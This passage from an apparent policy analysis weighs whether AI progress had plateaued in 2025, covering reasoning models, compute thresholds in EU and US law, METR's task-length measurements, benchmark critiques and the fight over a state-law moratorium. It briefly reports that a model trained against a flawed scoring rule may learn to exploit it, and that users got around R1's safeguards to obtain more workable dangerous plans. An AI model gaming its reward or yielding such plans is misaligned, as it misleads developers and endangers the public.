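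OpenAI had trained the preview on most of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much that had helped. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different version. The Decoder reported that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. That was still far ahead of GPT-4o, but the December headline had described a system that nobody could buy. Inference compute has diminishing returns too, since using 172 times as much of it only halved the share of puzzles the preview got wrong.

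The gains were largest where a computer could check the answer. In OpenAI's comparisons, human graders strongly preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. DeepSeek's team saw little improvement over V3 in software engineering, because each attempt took too long to test during training. The team could not build a reliable scoring rule for tasks such as writing, and a model trained against an unreliable one may learn to exploit its flaws.

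These results contradicted the claim that AI capabilities had hit a ceiling, at least in subjects with checkable answers, but they did not test the claim about pretraining. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning while its pretraining was unchanged, so the gain does not show whether a larger pretraining run would also have helped. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, thought it would not have, and wrote for ARC Prize that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." That was a reasonable guess, but nobody had reported running the experiment. Pretraining still mattered, since Guo and colleagues credited much of R1's success to abilities that V3 had already learned from pretraining text rich in mathematics and code.

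### Why the targeting argument grew stronger

In 2024, supporters of the targeting argument relied mainly on examples of small models that beat larger, older ones. R1 was a better example because DeepSeek had published enough information to estimate its compute.

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate, 6 × parameters × tokens, puts its pretraining at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Even if every practice answer R1-Zero generated had run to the maximum length, reinforcement learning would have added only a few percent. R1 therefore used about a third of the compute set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet roughly matched o1 on several tests. A model near the frontier in reasoning could thus fall below every threshold in the dispute, although R1 did not confirm Newsom's warning about dangerous models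 below the line.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, worked out what would follow if developers put most of their extra compute into inference. Earlier research suggested that ten times the inference compute often helps about as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute. Ord used a figure within that range:

effective compute = pretraining compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

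A model pretrained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one pretrained with nearly 10^27. Its training compute would be well under the European threshold, but it would perform like a model well over the American one.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. With an exponent of 0.5, the same model would match a run of 10^26 operations, and with an exponent of 1 it would match 10^28. Ord also noted that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, so a GPT-4-level model might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. But developers were raising that limit quickly, and OpenAI had still seen improvement when it ran o3 with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

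Some consequences would make AI less dangerous. A developer whose new model needs 100 times as much inference can run only 1% as many copies when it is ready. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give researchers time to study them. Anyone who steals such a model or downloads an open one also has to pay for the computing needed to run it. However, a well-funded user could spend enormous amounts on computing for a few important tasks, and a rule based only on training compute would not account for this.

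It matters a great deal whether developers spend inference compute before or after release. Before release, they can have a model reason at length to produce better training text, or train a new model to give immediately the answers an earlier model reached only after long reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at the board game Go by repeating the second method many times. Ord thought a similar loop might produce explosive growth in language models' abilities. This compute all goes into making a model, so a sufficiently broad count of training compute would include it.

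Compute that customers use after release is harder to regulate. Ord observed that existing thresholds target "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas a limit on inference would cover a model when one customer used it but not when another did. One possible fix was to keep the limit of 10^26 and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Ord conceded that this would be more complicated and have fewer clear boundaries.

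Caputo, approaching the problem from a legal perspective, argued that if pretraining stopped yielding much, leading developers would stay near the same level, chips would become easier to get, and many more companies would catch up. Regulators had implicitly relied on having only a few companies to watch. Caputo's most direct replacement for the pretraining threshold was to count all the compute used to develop and run a model, with cloud providers reporting unusually heavy inference. This reporting would reveal something about what customers were doing, and Caputo warned that governments could abuse such powers. The approach might also fail technically if dangerous uses needed no more compute than harmless ones. Caputo therefore put more weight on transparency and on regulators' own expertise.

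Neither Ord nor Caputo treated the problem as a reason to stop regulating. Caputo pointed out that in a true plateau the existing rules would work much as before, because there would be few new capabilities to govern. The rules fail only if capabilities keep rising by other means. An opponent of regulation therefore cannot easily use reasoning models to argue that thresholds miss the most capable systems and also argue that progress has slowed enough for rules to wait.

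### How California and the EU changed the count

By September 2025, both California and the European Commission counted more than pretraining compute toward their thresholds. California's SB 53, and later New York's amended RAISE Act, included compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts any "other material modifications" the developer makes, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

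SB 53 uses compute only to determine which models and developers it covers. The largest developers it covers must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess their models against those thresholds and review the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A faulty compute count can therefore leave a model outside the law, but it does not change what a developer must look for in a covered model.

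The European rule depended on the word "cumulative", which the AI Act uses to describe training compute. Caputo had doubted that the word could cover reasoning models unless regulators "stretched" it "quite far". The European Commission did so in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. By that reasoning, the compute used to generate R1-Zero's millions of wrong answers would also count.

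The guidelines also list compute that a company may leave out:

- safety tests and other purely diagnostic work
- research whose only product is what the staff learned from it
- the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can obtain
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one

Excluding the parent model's compute and public synthetic data could matter a great deal. DeepSeek used R1 to teach several smaller models to reason. A company doing the same in Europe would count the compute used to train the smaller model and generate any private examples, but not the compute used to train the parent. DeepSeek's team also found answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages in V3's pretraining data. Some of a model's ability can thus come from another company's computing that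 isn't counted in the model's total. The Commission excluded public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

Compute used to answer customers' queries does not count either, because the Act's explanatory text refers to work done "prior to deployment". But a provider must count the compute it uses to train a model further after release. The Commission treats such updates as part of the same model, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages.

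The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A company above the threshold can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The threshold is therefore less decisive in Europe than in California. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the duties with fines.

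### A model just under the European threshold

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, trains it to reason by reinforcement learning and then lets customers use 1,000 times the normal inference on hard problems. By Ord's formula, the extra inference is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 126, so on suitable problems the model would perform like one pretrained with more than 10^27 operations. The table shows how the rules would treat this model.

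| Rule | Reinforcement learning adds 5% (total 9.45 × 10^24) | Reinforcement learning adds 20% (total 1.08 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No presumption of systemic risk; the Commission may still designate the model | Presumed to pose systemic risk; the company must notify the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not covered | Not covered |

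The executive order and SB 1047 would not have covered this model either. The company would come under the California or New York law only if it used about ten times as much compute on later training as on pretraining. In Europe, a modest increase in reinforcement learning would change the model's legal status. The thousandfold increase in inference would not affect the compute count, although it adds far more to the model's performance.

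The European threshold is also imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a company could report 9.45 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was above 10^25. If the true figure was below the threshold, the company would have no duty to notify anyone. The Commission would then have to discover the model's abilities itself or hear about them from its scientific panel, which is why Caputo's call for more expertise inside government matters.

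### From a flawed trigger to no rule

The targeting argument therefore shows that a trigger based on training compute can miss models that matter. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning fixes part of this problem, but does not address heavy use of compute at inference or abilities learned from another model's outputs.

Even if dangerous models can fall below a compute threshold, that alone does not show that governments should have no rules for frontier models. Repealing the threshold would leave those models unregulated and also free the models above it. The better argument for repeal is that any trigger for regulation imposes burdens. Lower thresholds would reach small companies, capability tests need skilled staff, and monitoring inference intrudes on customers. Someone who thinks serious harm is unlikely could reasonably decide that no available trigger justifies its burdens.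 But reasoning models are not evidence that harm is unlikely. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that users could get around R1's safeguards, and that its stronger reasoning made the dangerous plans it then produced more workable.

According to the California State Assembly, TechNet and other trade groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, so their formal position left room for a rule.

By September 2026 a middle position had become common among researchers. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes it as keeping training thresholds for a first screening while adding oversight of how people run the models, which is close to Heim and Koessler's 2024 proposal. Most of the additional oversight had not yet been put into practice. *Beyond Training* faults engineers for designing ways to monitor and verify inference without fitting them into any policy, and policy writers for proposing duties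 without asking which tools could carry them out.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, including its compute threshold, so that it still describes the frontier. Under the law, as reproduced by AGORA, the department must consider whether developers can know before training that the rule will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test does poorly on the first criterion because nobody can run it on a model before it is trained. A limit on inference compute has the same problem because developers learn how much customers will use only after release.

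## 2025: task-length measurements and the critiques of benchmarks

Legislators who wanted to know whether AI was still improving had little to go on besides benchmark scores. These were hard to combine into a trend, because models often went from failing a new test to nearly solving it within a few years, and scores on different tests weren't comparable. In March 2025 METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a scale that could cover both GPT-2 and the newest systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rated models by the length of the tasks they could finish, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

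### How METR measures a time horizon

The first version used 170 tasks. Sixty-six tasks, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are open-ended machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

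METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. It collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR calculated the length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Thirteen models, released between 2019 and 2025, tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

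For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The curve is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. The horizon for any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

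Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the paper, had a 50% chance of completing a 59-minute task (its 50% horizon) and an 80% chance of completing a task of about 15 minutes (its 80% horizon). A logistic curve through those two points has a slope (β) of about 1 and gives the model roughly a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

The 50% horizons of newly released models had doubled about every seven months (212 days) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon and have less effect on the trend.

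The slope also affects forecasts far more than the level does. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the date when models could do a month-long task would slip by 0.6 years if every measured horizon were double the true value, and by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long as measured. Plateau claims are about the slope, so objections to the level of the estimates do little to support them.

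### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 164 days (5.4 months) after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a steady doubling time, the expected horizon is

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time in months)

Over that period, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 with a seven-month doubling time and 2.5 with a four-month doubling time, which is close to the pace METR had seen among models released since 2024. The table compares both figures with METR's measurements, first on the original tasks and then on a larger set that METR introduced in January 2026.

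| 50% time horizon, in minutes | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (measured) | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 if horizons doubled every seven months | 95 | 102 |
| GPT-5 if horizons doubled every four months | 142 | 153 |
| GPT-5 (measured, with 95% interval) | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |

On the original tasks, GPT-5's result almost exactly matched the projection for four-month doubling. The interval also includes the seven-month projection, so this result alone does not show which pace was right. A model no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored about 56 minutes, which is below the interval. On the larger set of tasks, even the seven-month projection is below the interval.

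METR found in March 2026 that a fitting mistake had inflated recent models' time horizons, and correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. A 20% cut would still leave GPT-5 at about 171 minutes on the larger set.

Many people found GPT-5 underwhelming at launch, as Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* reported, but it was on or above METR's task-length trend. METR's estimates rose further for later models, to two hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, added in December. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20.

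### Objections to the time horizon

That last interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 14 of the original 170 took a person eight hours or more. The larger set has 228 tasks, 31 of them that long, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Switching to the larger set also lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

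One of the original paper's main authors replied to critics on METR's website in January 2026, conceding that many people overstated the precision of the results and admitting having "no idea" whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author still defended the long-run slope, arguing that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000 and that errors in individual times hardly affect a trend over that range. The reply is convincing for the years up to 2025 but weaker for models near the top of the scale. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

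A second complaint was that nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR applied the method to other fields, including mathematics contests, science questions and simulated robotics, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and using a computer as a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current estimates, describes growth in these other fields as similarly exponential. On a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, which still puzzled the METR author. Lawmakers can learn something about the risk of cyberattacks from METR's tasks, but they need other tests for biological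 weapons.

Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Each extra feature cut the success rate by about eight percentage points. Models did worse on messier tasks but showed no sign of improving more slowly on them. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

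### How reliable a model has to be

The choice of 50% can also be challenged, since an employer would not hire someone who fails half the time. If the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet held at the extremes, its 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not publish such figures. Estimating them would require around 300 varied tasks in every band of length, and if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

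Even the 80% figures are uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the task data, concluded that the 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR had not allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. But METR's own check in March 2026 found that, for recent models, reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve raised the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

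Reliability matters more for some uses than for others. A hospital may need a model that almost never fails, but an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked may be able to keep trying. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retries help.

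The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further problem in how the scale converts time into difficulty. Tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the models of late 2024 weaker evidence of progress, but the growth in 2025 came after models had passed the range where difficulty barely rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend.

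### A plateau in METR's own data?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed the exponential trend. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Growth on the fitted curve was fastest on 6 June 2025, a date already past. They suggested that gains from pretraining had flattened and that reasoning training had supplied a second burst, which might soon flatten too. They argued that exponential growth would then end without another breakthrough. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

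Their curve depends heavily on a few models because the fit minimizes squared errors in minutes. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% counts 1,600 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by 10%. The curve also implies a ceiling of only a little over three hours. A curve of this type reaches half its final height when growth is fastest, which here would be mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already well above that ceiling. In the month the paper appeared, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

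The general warning was better supported than the specific curve. The reanalysis that questioned METR's 80% figures also found that four growth curves, one of which levels off, fit the existing data equally well. In defense of its exponential, METR makes the related point that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. Data from a period of growth can neither rule out a later plateau nor show that one has begun.

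### Slower developers and unusable code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI tools slowed programmers down in a study METR ran between February and June 2025. One would expect a model that can do an hour of programming on its own to save them time.

The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each. For nearly every task, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

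Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The setting was hard for AI because the projects were large and mature, with strict standards, and the developers already knew the code well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues say the result does not show that AI is useless elsewhere, or that later models would not help in the same setting. The study's most durable finding may be how badly the developers judged their own speed, since many claims about AI's usefulness rest on such judgments.

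METR then asked why a model with a one-hour horizon had been so little help. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), published in August, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 tasks from two of the same projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. The logistic curve from March predicts about 43% for tasks of that length, so by this measure the benchmark predicted performance on real software well. But when METR staff read a sample of 15 submissions, they found none that could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each submission that passed, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

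Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves. In a larger study, published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers review 296 submissions from five models without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written code that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of it. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that they would reject about half of the AI submissions that passed the automatic tests. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR did not treat the result as a fixed limit on their ability.

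The plateau question is about rates of improvement. Measured by the maintainers' decisions, models improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than on the automatic tests. That would be a reason to doubt benchmark trends if it held up, but METR called the evidence weak. When METR looked only at models that had led the field on release, the difference shrank to about four points, with a standard error of 12.

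In August 2025, METR began repeating its developer trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its February 2026 update reported that tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers returning from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. Some developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helped most, and METR thought the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. It began to redesign the study.

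In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast. METR had reason to be wary of this self-reported figure, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

### A leaderboard, some puzzles and 445 benchmarks

METR was examining its own measurements. Other researchers went after the tests that companies used to advertise their models.

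Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), whose authors included Sara Hooker and Sayash Kapoor, found that a few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because with random error in each score, the highest of 27 will typically be about two standard errors above the models' true level.

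Google and OpenAI had also each received around a fifth of all Arena data, and training on such data could improve results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. The study's evidence is a good reason to distrust small differences in rank, but it has little bearing on whether models could solve harder mathematics problems or finish longer tasks than a year before.

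In June, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles became hard enough. Near that level of difficulty, they began to reason less, even though they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help much.

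Within days, Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a rebuttal titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models had failed in Apple's tests had no solution. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so 15 disks take 32,767 moves, too many to write out within the models' output limits. Several models could instead write a short program that produced the whole solution. Lawsen later said that the rebuttal had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

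The output limit only partly explains the failures. Models were failing at around ten disks, even though the 1,023 moves required fit easily within the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication from July 2025, found that models still had trouble at about eight disks when they could proceed in small steps, but solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones. Apple had found a real weakness in carrying out long, repetitive procedures exactly, but not a general ceiling on reasoning. Its paper did not compare successive generations of models, so it could not show that progress had slowed.

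The broadest critique, *Measuring What Matters*, came in November from a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About half were meant to measure vague or disputed concepts, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. METR's work meets those standards fairly well, since METR states what it measures and reports wide uncertainty intervals, but its critics also questioned its construct validity.

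### The measurement argument

Opponents of frontier AI rules made little use of these studies. None of the critiques argued that governments should wait, and few, if any, policy documents from 2025 seem to have used one as their main reason for opposing a law. Opponents more often made a general demand for stronger evidence before legislating. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which had answered Hooker on thresholds, warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used similar demands to delay regulation.

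Some opponents of regulation made arguments that depended on the benchmarks being accurate. Transformer reported that after GPT-5 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, welcomed the similar scores of leading models. People who wanted to slow AI development relied on measurements more openly. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart helped build support for a slowdown, including from Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

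The flaws behind the measurement argument are real, but they do not always make models look better than they are. Automatic scoring and private testing do have that effect. Apple's impossible puzzles, however, made models look worse, and METR's second trial was missing the tasks on which AI saved the most time. Kwa and colleagues put only limited effort into getting the best performance out of most models, and regarded their results as a reasonable lower bound. A legislator who rejects all of this evidence loses the case for rapid progress, but also has no measurements to show that progress has stopped or that dangerous abilities are absent.

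If the errors instead all ran in one direction and made every horizon twice as long as it should be, models would reach any given level one doubling later, a delay of four to seven months at the growth rates METR measured. If the horizons were ten times too long, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or between 13 and 23 months. Passing a law and bringing it into force can take that long. To justify a much longer wait, an opponent of regulation would have to show that progress on real work is far slower than progress on tests. The best evidence for that in METR's studies was the slower improvement measured by the maintainers' decisions, and METR considered that evidence weak.

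The argument that benchmarks are flawed has more force against some rules than others. All the laws in the dispute mainly use training compute to determine which models they cover, so a flawed benchmark does not change their coverage. Flawed benchmarks matter more where a developer must judge whether a model is safe to release. New York's RAISE Act required such a judgment before Governor Hochul negotiated changes to it, and a company with poor tests could easily have judged a safe model unsafe or an unsafe one safe. A duty to publish test methods and results does not require the tests to be good, and would help outsiders find the bad ones. For example, it was independent researchers who identified Meta's 27 private versions.

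## 2025: the moratorium fight, GPT-5 and the White House

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The proposal would have blocked the frontier AI rules then pending in New York and Illinois, along with most other state laws written specifically for AI. Its supporters rarely argued that AI had stopped improving, although that claim would have helped justify such a long delay. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, two White House officials came much closer to saying that AI had plateaued.

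### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

The proposal was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides or blocks state laws. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, both favored preemption and explained the proposal's terms in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law that singled out AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any program that used statistics to produce a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. States could still have enforced laws that treated AI like any other technology, such as a general ban on deceptive business practices, and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

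Congress could have passed federal AI rules during the proposed ten-year moratorium, but it would not have been required to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that states would have lost the power to enforce most of their AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them.

House Republicans put the moratorium in a large budget bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The House passed the bill on 22 May. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, but support collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* attributes the defeat to stiff opposition from state lawmakers and attorneys general. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, counted 17 Republican governors, 20 Republican attorneys general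 and 130 Republican state lawmakers among the moratorium's opponents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the record of a hearing that September.

### What the moratorium's supporters argued

Thierer had been calling for a moratorium since 2024. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), an April filing to a House committee, he counted more than 900 AI bills introduced nationwide by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. The bills used different definitions of "artificial intelligence". Thierer argued that small companies could not afford to follow dozens of conflicting laws, and that China was rapidly catching up. He named SB 1047 as the kind of law a moratorium should stop. He wanted a "learning period" like the one Congress created in 2004, when it held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

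Thierer's argument and the timing argument both recommend delay, but for nearly opposite reasons. Thierer thought AI was changing too fast for legislators to write good rules, whereas the timing argument is that AI is changing too slowly to need them.

Supporters made similar arguments at a House hearing on 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill (transcript in Hendrix 2025, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*). Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chaired the hearing, said that companies were developing AI at "breakneck speed". Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce wanted a pause so that Congress could get the rules right, and warned against copying Europe. He said that American developers had produced 40 leading models in 2024, compared with 15 from Chinese developers and three from European ones. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, conceded that nobody wanted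 the moratorium to last ten years. He hoped it would last only months, and saw the ten-year term as a way to get everyone to negotiate.

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that about half of the states' proposals dealt with deepfakes. Others would require companies to tell people when AI helped make decisions about their health care, schooling or jobs. Her answer weakens the 900-bill count as an argument about frontier models, because few of the bills concerned such models. In his own filing, Thierer mentioned measures similar to SB 1047 in only three other states.

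Even a few conflicting laws could still cause real trouble, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. At the September hearing, Lieu asked what a company should do if one state demanded tests in 27 areas and another in 35. Neil Richards, a law professor who had called broad preemption reckless, agreed that complying would be "very challenging". This is the best argument for a single national rule, and it doesn't depend on how quickly AI is improving.

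The argument about competition with China depends on the pace of progress. If the best models had stopped improving, Chinese companies would eventually catch up regardless of what American states did, and a lead of a few months would matter little. Supporters of the moratorium who warned of a race with China therefore had good reason not to claim a plateau.

Those who cited a plateau could have argued for delaying regulation on other grounds. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", a paper that compares AI to electricity, which took decades to show up in productivity statistics. The outside world will act as "a speed limit" on what AI can do, according to the summary in *How GPT-5 surprised me*, a newspaper column reprinted in the Oman Observer. For example, GPT-4 reportedly beat 90% of test takers on the bar exam but could not come close to working as a lawyer.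 Someone who accepts this argument can expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its capabilities keep rising, so evidence against a plateau would not refute it.

Thierer does not rely on the paper in his filing or testimony, though, and the column used it mainly to interpret GPT-5. The paper would have been awkward to cite in support of a moratorium. Hospitals and law firms adopt new tools slowly because of liability, training and habit, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack faces few of those obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted governments to gather evidence and make society more resilient, and some state disclosure laws would have helped with that.

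### What GPT-5 was, and why it disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* describes it as a system that sends each request to one of several models. A fast model handled simple questions and a reasoning model handled harder ones. OpenAI also offered a more powerful version called Pro.

The launch went badly. The software that chose between the models malfunctioned, so people who thought they were testing OpenAI's best model were often testing a weaker one. Users also ran into strict limits, and many wanted the friendlier GPT-4o back, which OpenAI restored. Transformer reported a week after the release that Altman had admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things".

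The name also led people to expect a jump in compute like those behind GPT-3 and GPT-4, but GPT-5 was not a significantly bigger model. Altman, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, said OpenAI was short of chips. He said it could have built another giant model but could not have served everyone who wanted to use it, so it tried to make a very capable model that was cheap to run. Kapoor told the Financial Times that GPT-5's performance in his tests was middling but that it was cost-effective and much faster than other models. CSET compared the strategy to the original ChatGPT, which became popular in 2022 because it was easy to use, although its underlying model had attracted little attention months earlier.

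GPT-5 showed that the best available models were still improving on METR's task-length measure, at or above the earlier trend. But because it was not much bigger than earlier models, it could not show whether a much larger pretraining run would still have brought worthwhile gains.

The impression of a slowdown also depended on which older model people compared GPT-5 with. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier. If time horizons double every seven months, GPT-5 should have managed tasks only about 1.4 times as long as o3 could, but about 17 times as long as GPT-4, which was 29 months old. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* said that GPT-5 did look like a step change compared with GPT-4, and predicted that later improvements would arrive continually instead of in big jumps every two years. Dean Ball said that models had improved more between April 2024 and April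 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

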